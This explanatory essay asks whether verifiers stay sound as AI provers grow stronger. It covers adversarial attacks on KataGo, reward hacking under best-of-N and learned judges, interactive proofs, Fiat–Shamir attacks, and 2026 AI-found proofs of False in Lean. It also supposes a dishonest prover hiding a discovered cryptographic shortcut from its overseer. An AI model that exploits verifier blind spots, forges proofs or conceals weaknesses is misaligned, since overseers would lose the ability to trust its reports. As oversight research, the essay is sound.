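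Light tails don't guarantee good results if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a verifier that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on those within one standard deviation of average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. With enough candidates, though, the highest-scoring answer will usually be an overrated one no more than one standard deviation above average, and adding more candidates won't change that.

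Kwa and colleagues suggest that this sort of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they optimised hard against small reward models. If so, a reward model's errors would do the most damage when they occur alongside the features that make an answer bad, such as confident padding.

Experiments with best-of-N selection have had mixed results, as one would expect if the pattern of errors matters. In Reddy and Karmakar's small set of programs, a randomly chosen program scored 0.08 on average. When the learned verifier chose the program, the score peaked with about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 with 2,048. Choosing by running the programs instead gave a score of 0.83.

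In a much larger set of possible programs, the quality of the programs chosen by a weak verifier levelled off instead of collapsing. The verifier's scores correlated with quality at about 0.5, but with 4,096 candidates its choices scored only 32% as high as an exact check's would have. A stronger learned verifier kept finding better programs as the number of candidates grew to 4,096, although its choices fell further behind the exact check's.

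Correlation can also understate how well a verifier selects answers. When language models judged real code, their scores correlated only about 0.12 with the test results, but the programs they chose from 32 candidates achieved 74% of the ideal score. Many of the programs were already good, and the judges were better at picking one of the best than at scoring the whole range. An overseer planning to use best-of-N selection therefore has to test the verifier on the top-scoring answers, with as many candidates as it will judge in use.

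None of this lowers W, which concerns provers that submit only wrong answers. For them, a larger search can only raise the chance of acceptance. Best-of-N selection can improve results because the prover's answers include good ones. Well-behaved errors therefore make a verifier useful for choosing among honest attempts without making it sound.

### Does it take a stronger player to find a blind spot?

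The fourth step assumes that search comes with strength. Attacks on programs that play Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, show that one can exist without the other. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. KataGo is a player rather than a verifier, but it has to judge which positions are safe, and an attacker can win by reaching one that it misjudges.

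Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a separate program to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule to stop this and trained a new attacker. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect.

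This ring attack won over 97% of games against the original KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo normally plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attackers were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs. People could also learn the ring attack and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. So finding KataGo's blind spot took a search aimed at this particular opponent, rather than greater general ability or more training compute. Similarly, a verifier at least as capable as its prover may still be easy to fool.

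The attack also worked against several other superhuman Go programs without further training, though less reliably. Keeping a verifier secret may therefore give limited protection if an attacker can practise on a similar one.

The flaw Wang and colleagues found in KataGo was simple enough to explain to a beginner. They point out that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, since no computer can play Go perfectly. But before the attack they reasonably expected these to be hard to find, because training by self-play should already have removed the easy ones. Years of games between near-identical players had apparently done little to train KataGo against this one.

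### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022, and the repaired program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers to test this repair and two other defences (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table shows how often the attackers won. KataGo becomes superhuman when it examines about 64 positions per move, so the KataGo-based defenders were all well above human level.

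| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
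| Different type of neural network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer also classed two of the later attacks as ring attacks. To a person, the variations look much alike and call for the same defence. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the examples in its training without learning the general rule.

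The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in the series. Over those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as retraining the defender to resist them. But each new attacker needed only a fraction of the total compute that had gone into the defender, including KataGo's original training. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5%.

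Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and that training with a wider variety of opponents might help. They also suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still searching, but then the defender would no longer be fixed. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published test of whether newer versions resist freshly trained attackers.

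Go ought to favour the defender, since it has clear rules, few legal moves and a program far better than its opponents. The failures are therefore strong evidence that high average ability doesn't remove blind spots, but weaker evidence that every learned verifier must fail. All the programs learned mainly by self-play, which may have caused the weakness. An attacker in Go also gets many moves to steer the game towards a bad position, whereas a verifier that judges a single short answer gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

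### What if the prover isn't looking for blind spots?

The third step assumes that something pushes the prover towards the verifier's errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research institute FAR.AI, argues that the danger is greatest when the checker directly supplies the main system's training reward. The danger is lower when the main system's goal depends little on the checker's output, as when researchers use a separate tool to inspect the main system's internals.

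Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, went further in 2022, arguing that a safe system would not need a robust grader (a verifier that rates plans) because it would not search for plans that fool one. His example is a mother with two possible sons. One wants her to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As they grow cleverer, the first finds ways to impress her without working, while the second has no reason to look for any. The second would try to avoid being fooled by a plan that only seemed like hard work, because it would not get him what he wants.

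Turner accepts the blind-spot argument for a system that cares only about its grade. He expects a superintelligent system of this kind to defeat any grader, even for a task as simple as making diamonds. He concludes that developers should instead build a system that wants diamonds, which would also consider far fewer plans than one that searches every possibility for the highest grade.

Critics replied that this only moves the problem. Developers still have to give the system the right goal using imperfect information. If they mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds, it may adopt pictures as its goal and pursue them with all its ability. From the developers' point of view, it would still be exploiting their error, even though it would not be trying to fool anyone.

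Turner answered that a goal doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who loses one of their many habits involving sweets still likes sweets, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest grade. The critics worried more about wrong habits, such as the liking for pictures, than missing ones. They also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the system can't find its remaining errors. That depends on how hard those errors are to find, and neither side had measurements to settle it.

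Turner's argument is also about what a finished system wants, and he did not object to using graders in training. Training can reward a verifier's errors even if the prover has no wish to deceive, as it did in the experiments on training against judges. Best-of-N selection can also pick answers that the verifier overrates, even when every attempt is honest. A well-meaning prover would not deliberately search for blind spots, but these effects would remain.

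An overseer would also need to know which kind of prover it had, and uncertainty about that is one of the main reasons to use a verifier. If the overseer could be sure the prover had good intentions, the verifier would only have to catch honest mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that even this easier task is hard when the prover is strong.

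## Which checks hold against a prover of any strength?

The blind-spot argument is strongest against learned verifiers. Other verifiers follow a written procedure, and mathematicians can prove that any prover, however capable, has only a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted. This holds even if the verifier is far weaker than the prover and its program is published in advance. But the claim must have an exact meaning, and if the verifier checks only a sample of the claim's consequences, the prover must not be able to predict which ones.

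### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a prover claims the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50. The verifier sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C were correct, the two would agree for every r.

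| Random vector r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The four vectors are equally likely, so each trial catches the error with probability 1/2. The chance that twenty trials with fresh vectors all miss it is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

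The verifier misses a wrong C with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between C and the true product. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then D_ij × r_j plus a sum that doesn't involve r_j. The verifier misses the error only if this entry is zero, and for any outcome of the other coin flips, at most one of the two values of r_j makes it zero.

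Each trial takes at most about 3n² multiplications, and the verifier never computes the true product. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty trials take at most about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

Suppose the verifier always uses the vector (1, 0). It then checks only the first column of C, which is correct, so it accepts the false answer every time. The worst-case false acceptance rate W is 100% even after twenty checks, compared with about one in a million when the vectors are random.

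The verifier's program is fixed in both cases, and the prover may have a copy of it, but only one case also fixes the test vectors. When the vectors are random, every false matrix is likely to fail, so the prover can't find one that reliably passes.

The prover must also submit its answer before the verifier draws the vectors, and a limit on the number of submissions helps. Twenty trials are too few if the prover may submit a million false answers, but each extra trial halves the chance that a given false answer passes. Sixty trials take only three times as much work and reduce the chance that any of the million passes to less than one in a trillion.

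People could use the same method, though they may make arithmetic mistakes. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their theory of human checking. In their example, which assumes figures for how demanding each task is, a person can meet the target error rates by doing five random checks, but not by spending the same total effort on multiplying the matrices directly.

These checks work only if the claim is exact. C either equals AB or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, multiplying both sides by a random vector can reveal the error. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a contract is fair. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical interactive proofs assume a mathematically well-defined computation, so claims that depend on human judgment are a separate problem.

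### How a conversation can check a huge sum

Some exact claims need no random questions, because the prover can supply a short proof, such as the factors of a large number, that the verifier checks in full. For other claims, every known written proof is far too long to read, but a conversation with the prover can help.

*iSMC* (2026), a paper on checking the output of software that analyses system designs, notes that interaction helps only if the verifier's questions are random. If the questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof.

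The sum-check protocol, from around 1990, shows how random questions help a verifier. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 40 variables, that sum has about a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds because the protocol removes one variable per round.

An example with two variables shows how a round works. Let g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9, but the prover claims 10. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100.

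1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. The true formula gives 1 + 8 = 9, which would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 8x + 1, which gives 1 + 9 = 10.
3. The verifier draws a random x between 0 and 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41. The true total is 36.

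The prover has replaced one false claim with another that has fewer variables. It would have escaped only if the verifier had drawn x = 0, the one point where the two formulas agree. The remaining rounds work the same way until no variables are left, and the verifier then calculates a single value of g itself.

A cleverer prover can't improve these odds much, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If g has n variables, each of degree at most d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the prover's chance of success is at most nd/p. With 40 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in ten quadrillion.

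### Which claims can a verifier check this way?

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, which shows how much a verifier can check by questioning a prover. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can prove to a verifier that makes random choices and runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Searching every line of play may take longer than the age of the universe, but the verifier can check the prover's answer quickly.

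An honest prover has to work out the answer and respond to the verifier's questions, which may take an impractical amount of time. IP = PSPACE guarantees that even an all-powerful prover will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier of a false claim, but not that any real AI system could convince it of a true one. For very hard problems, completeness is therefore a more serious obstacle than soundness.

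Later protocols also limit the work of the honest prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) review them in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published one for computations that many processors working in parallel could finish very quickly. Its prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier in nearly linear time, little more than it takes to read the input. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum extended the approach to polynomial-time computations that need little memory, using a fixed number of rounds. If a computation takes a trillion steps on an input of a million numbers, a nearly linear check might take tens of millions of steps, depending on the protocol.

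Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, found that the prover's overhead still restricted working systems to fairly small computations. They also stress that such a proof shows only that the prover ran the specified program correctly, not that the program was the right one. A company could use such a protocol to prove that a particular neural network produced a particular answer, but the answer might still be false.

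### Statistical and computational soundness

Freivalds' check and the sum-check protocol have statistical soundness, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has at most a small, stated chance of getting a false claim accepted. Many practical systems have only computational soundness, which holds against provers that run in polynomial time and can't solve some problem assumed to be hard.

Checking takes less work under the weaker guarantee. In one of Chen and colleagues' statistically sound protocols, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A computationally sound version needs only a fixed number of rounds. Computational soundness also allows very short proofs for every claim that has an ordinary written proof of reasonable length.

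Many of these systems use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, such as one of 256 bits. The prover sends the hash of a long proof. The verifier then picks a few places in the proof at random, and the prover reveals what is there, along with data that lets the verifier check those parts against the hash. There are more possible texts than hashes, so some texts must have the same hash. A prover that could find suitable pairs of such texts could change its proof after seeing which places the verifier picked. Finding any pair with the same 256-bit hash by blind search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

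The first step of the blind-spot argument therefore holds for a computationally sound verifier, which does have blind spots. Its soundness depends on the last step failing because the prover can't find them. A slightly longer hash would offset a millionfold (about 2²⁰) increase in the prover's computing power. But a better algorithm could remove most of the protection at once, and a prover that can do original mathematics is more likely to find one. The kind of soundness a verifier has therefore matters more as provers get stronger.

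A later breakthrough doesn't make an earlier check less reliable, provided the verifier asked fresh random questions and the prover couldn't yet break the assumption the check relies on. Encryption is different, because an attacker can record messages today and read them once someone breaks the encryption.

### When a hash replaces the verifier's questions

Many proof systems need no interaction between the prover and the verifier. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random questions with a hash of the prover's messages, so the prover can write a complete proof alone and anyone can check it later.

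If a hash of A, B and C determined the twenty vectors in Freivalds' check, the prover could also calculate the vectors before submitting anything. It could keep changing the wrong entry in C, recalculate the vectors each time, and submit only a version that passed. This would take about a million attempts, all made in private. With 128 vectors it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is too many to carry out, as long as the hash is as unpredictable as coin tosses.

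Security proofs usually assume that the hash function behaves like a random function. A real hash function is a short program that anyone can run, including as part of another program. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that the idealised model can create confidence in systems that are completely insecure in practice.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this fact to attack a well-known proof system based on the 2008 protocol. Whatever hash function the system uses, they can construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false output. The computation includes the hash function, so it can calculate the verifier's questions as it runs and choose values that satisfy them. They can also rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before, but the verifier accepts a proof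 of whatever output they choose.

Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on protocols that researchers designed to fail. In the most practical version of the new attack, the prover has to choose the computation after learning which hash function the system uses. Versions without this requirement need either an extremely long chain of calculations or further assumptions. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier considers the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

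That is reassuring if a trusted person writes the program and the prover only runs it. It is less reassuring if an AI system both writes the program and proves what it outputs, because the prover can then choose a program that makes the attack work. The verifier can prevent the attack by going back to an interactive proof, in which it draws its own random numbers after each message from the prover.

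### When a hardness assumption weakens

Computational soundness also depends on certain problems staying hard to solve, and AI systems have begun to find new ways to solve them. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for some problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems to protect messages and digital signatures from future quantum computers, and some proof systems make similar assumptions.

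The new algorithm applies to structured lattices and exploits the extra algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient for cryptography. As Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the best practical attacks had essentially ignored this pattern and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as any others. For lattices built from a fixed number of blocks of size n, the algorithm's running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. If all the constants were 1, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise n^(log₂ n) from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, while 2ⁿ would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

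The algorithm's real constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current US standards based on structured lattices. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still far too many to be feasible. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, whereas the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in the standards.

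OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 had a similarly small practical effect. The hypothesis, on which many results in computer science depended, says that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

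In both cases, the theoretical assumption proved false or weaker than experts had thought, while systems of practical size remained safe. This doesn't guarantee that such systems will be safe in the next case. CIRG expects improvements to the lattice attack soon, and doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. US officials said on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. As Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the government has not said which systems have weaknesses.

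These companies chose to report what they found. A dishonest prover that discovered a shortcut would have good reason to keep it secret, and its false proofs would look just like valid ones, so an overseer might not learn that an assumption had failed. CIRG advises combining cryptographic systems with different mathematical foundations. A verifier can apply this advice by requiring two proofs that depend on unrelated assumptions, so that a dishonest prover has to break both assumptions. Where a statistically sound check is practical, it avoids the problem.

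### Training a model to prove its answers

A sound verifier is useful only if the prover can convince it, and ordinary language models don't learn to do so from correct answers alone. Amit and colleagues therefore trained "self-proving models", which give an answer and then try to prove it correct to a fixed verifier that people have written and proved sound. A model's "verifiability" is the share β of problems on which it convinces the verifier. If the verifier's soundness error is s, the model must be correct on at least β − s of the problems.

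One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the model can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that total, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No false answer can pass, whatever numbers the model supplies, so the soundness error is zero without any random questions. If the model claimed 12, the first check would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it claimed 3, the second would fail because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

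The models had only 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested each on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

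With plain examples, the model gave the right answer almost every time but failed to prove it on more than a third of the problems. A user who relied on the verifier would have rejected many correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. Examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation helped most. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples had shown, so they were not merely copying the procedure.

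The reinforcement learning was slow, taking about four million rounds of training compared with 100,000 for learning from examples. It also needs a model that can already produce some valid proofs, since it learns only from those the verifier accepts. But it can't cause the reward hacking seen with learned judges, because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the model can raise its reward only by proving more correct ones.

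Computing a greatest common divisor is easy, so this experiment doesn't show that a weak verifier can check work beyond its own ability. The theory covers any problem with an interactive proof, but each task needs its own proof system, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each one. The guarantee applies to the verifier's written procedure, not to the software that carries it out, which may contain bugs, as real proof checkers have.

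## Have proof checkers held up as AI models grew stronger?

The best evidence on whether checkers remain sound when implemented in real software comes from proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step. In 2026, AI models found several ways to make Lean, the most popular proof assistant, accept false theorems. Lean's developers fixed these flaws, and in October they began shipping a checker with a proof of its soundness.

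### How a small program checks a huge proof

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by a basic rule of logic. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but it has so many steps that they leave the work to a computer. A program called the proof assistant's kernel, which may be only a few thousand lines long, checks that each step follows the rules. It doesn't search for a proof or judge whether an idea is promising.

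*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example from the Linux operating system, which lets users load short programs into its core after a safety check. One such program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up u bytes, and the second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u, so it can't run past the end. But the safety check tracks only that the two sizes each lie between 0 and 800. It calculates that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

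An experimental extension to Linux lets the user attach a proof that the program is safe. The proof for this example has 33 steps. Some show that the second record starts at byte u, and others show that u + (800 − u) = 800. The last few assume that the program writes past byte 800 and derive a contradiction. Each step lists one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it depends on, so the checker only has to apply the rule to those steps and compare the result with the claimed conclusion.

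The same principle works for proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In August 2026, Claude agents produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents worked largely on their own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as there are in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take five months.

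The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes several intermediate statements that turned out to be false, including one that a reviewing agent had approved before another agent found a counterexample. These errors wasted time but didn't threaten the result, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement.

The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed that the theorems it relied on had been proved. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass even though neither had a real proof. Anthropic therefore planned to recheck the whole collection from its source files, including for circular arguments. All 29,511 theorems behind the final result passed the recheck.

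Anyone who relies on such a proof still has to trust the logic, the kernel and the software it runs on, and the formal statement of the theorem. The logic must be consistent, and the proof must not add axioms of its own. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement must mean what readers think it means, which was easy to confirm for Fermat's Last Theorem. People wrote the one-line statement themselves, and a program called Comparator confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib.

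### What stronger models found in 2026

One small bug can make a kernel fail completely. If the kernel accepts both A and "not A", a prover can get any claim B accepted, because A implies "A or B", and "not A" then rules out A, which leaves B. Researchers therefore test kernels by looking for a proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove. A kernel that accepts such a proof has a worst-case false acceptance rate of 100%, even if the bug rarely affects honest work.

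Some evidence already suggested that AI models would exploit flaws in Lean. A bug in the software around the kernel let incomplete proofs look successful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. But Rute (2025), writing on Lean's community forum in December, described such tricks as rare so far.

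In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used hints from experts to find seven proofs of False in Rocq, another major proof assistant. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but the hints for Rocq were better, so this is only weak evidence that Lean was sounder.

Stronger models then exposed five flaws in Lean within two months. The table also shows how two alternative kernels fared. Nanoda is an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean itself.

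| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw | Found with | Protection from other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hostile code running alongside the kernel could trick it | GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was safe |
| 28 July | The kernel left part of some definitions unchecked | An AI model the reports don't name | Nanoda didn't have this flaw, but an older version accepted the proof because of another; lean4lean had the same flaw |
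| 14 September | The kernel's answer could depend on which questions came earlier | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 14 September | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it should have rejected the proof | OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean is probably unaffected |
| 14 September | A memory error occurred in software beneath the kernel | OpenAI's internal models | Kernels that don't use that software were safe |

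The first of these mattered least because, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker who can run code in the same process as the kernel already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator avoids the problem by handling the untrusted proof separately.

The flaw fixed on 28 July 2026 was more serious because, according to Lean's release notes from that day, a prover could exploit it even when the user ran Comparator. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*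 (2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 credit the last three discoveries to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. All three flaws require specially constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect mathematicians who check their own work. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, as it does for someone overseeing a stronger AI system.

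Another flaw shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean has an optional shortcut that accepts the output of compiled code without having the kernel check the calculation. While using GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of one text-handling function didn't match its mathematical definition. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the company used the resulting contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel wasn't at fault, and listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed an extra one.

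Similar checkers faced stronger provers and began to fail, but more people were also looking for bugs by the summer. Neither OpenAI nor the other finders gave figures for the total search effort in these reports. The increase from no proofs of False in March to several by September can't all be attributed to stronger models. Still, it shows that a kernel's good record against one generation of models is poor evidence of soundness against the next.

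### Will attacks and repairs make a kernel sound?

De Moura argues that proof checkers will hold up as AI models grow stronger. A checker's kernel is a small program with a finite number of bugs, so if researchers keep attacking it and developers keep repairing it, the bugs should eventually run out. He also argues that independent kernels catch each other's errors.

The argument about finite bugs is sound if repairs don't add new ones and every bug has a reasonable chance of being found. The second condition depends on the attackers. Suppose a kernel has ten bugs, and each round of attacks has a 50% chance of finding each of five easy bugs but only a 1% chance of finding each of five hard ones. After ten rounds, the easy bugs are almost certainly gone, but four or five of the hard ones probably remain. By then, the kernel may have passed several rounds without a failure. If a new model has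 a 50% chance of finding each hard bug, it will probably expose about two in its first round.

A period without new exploits can mean that the kernel is sound or that current models have found all the exploits they can. The difference matters most when the prover is stronger than any model the developers have. As Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, better attackers find more exploits, but their failure to find one doesn't guarantee that none exists.

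A small program doesn't necessarily have few bugs either. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the original proof checker for Linux, which was about 5,000 lines long. Some of its rules were invalid, and it accepted some steps without checking them, including one of the 33 steps in the example about the 800-byte space. The researchers used such flaws to forge proofs that unsafe programs were safe.

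Lean's September changes still give a reason to expect progress. Besides repairing the known flaws, its developers made the kernel recheck rules that it generates itself and block some malformed definitions that only an earlier stage of the software had rejected. Such changes can stop attacks that depend on bugs nobody has found yet. A steady rise in the effort needed to find the next exploit, measured with the strongest models available, would be a useful sign of convergence, but counts of repaired bugs don't measure that effort.

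### Do independent kernels catch each other's errors?

A false proof checked by two kernels has to get past both, which is harder if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a prover can exploit an unrepaired flaw in each kernel on 18 days a year, or about 5% of the time. If those days are unrelated, both kernels are vulnerable on less than one day a year on average. Even then, the prover needs a single proof that exploits both flaws.

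The Collatz disproof got past both Lean's official kernel and an older version of nanoda by exploiting two unrelated bugs, one in each. The kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, so the prover could put anything there. That part contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Another user had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, about a week before the Lean flaw was reported.

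De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. The case also casts doubt on the assumption that failures are unrelated, because both bugs came to light at about the same time. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggests that models had become strong enough to find both bugs. If he is right, a new generation of models could expose flaws in every kernel at once, just when an overseer would most need the kernels to fail separately.

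Some kernels also share mistakes because they share code or ideas. Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares kernels, describes the checkers sonanoda and nanobruijn as modified copies of nanoda. Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the Arena's tests, which is reassuring about known errors but provides little evidence about new ones. Even separately written kernels can make the same mistake, as the official kernel and nanoda did in one of the September cases.

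Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checking is worthwhile. He wrote in July that he knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He favours an older design in which only a protected part of the program can create theorems, so the system need not store complete proofs for another program to check. He thinks storing them uses a lot of memory and encourages developers to put too much into the kernel, where a mistake can be fatal.

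The September results partly address his point, because nanoda rejected both exploits of one flaw in the official kernel. Researchers found that flaw by attacking the official kernel, not by noticing a disagreement between the two checkers. But a user who had run both would have rejected the false proofs, which is the protection an overseer needs.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the formal statement is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis deliberately wrote a misleading version of the conjecture in Lean and submitted a proof of it, which passed all six kernel checks.

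The trick depends on how Lean subtracts natural numbers. These can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The misleading version in effect requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be 0, not that the primes add up to the target. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards, because their sum is never greater than the target. Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6. The kernels correctly checked a true statement, but it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

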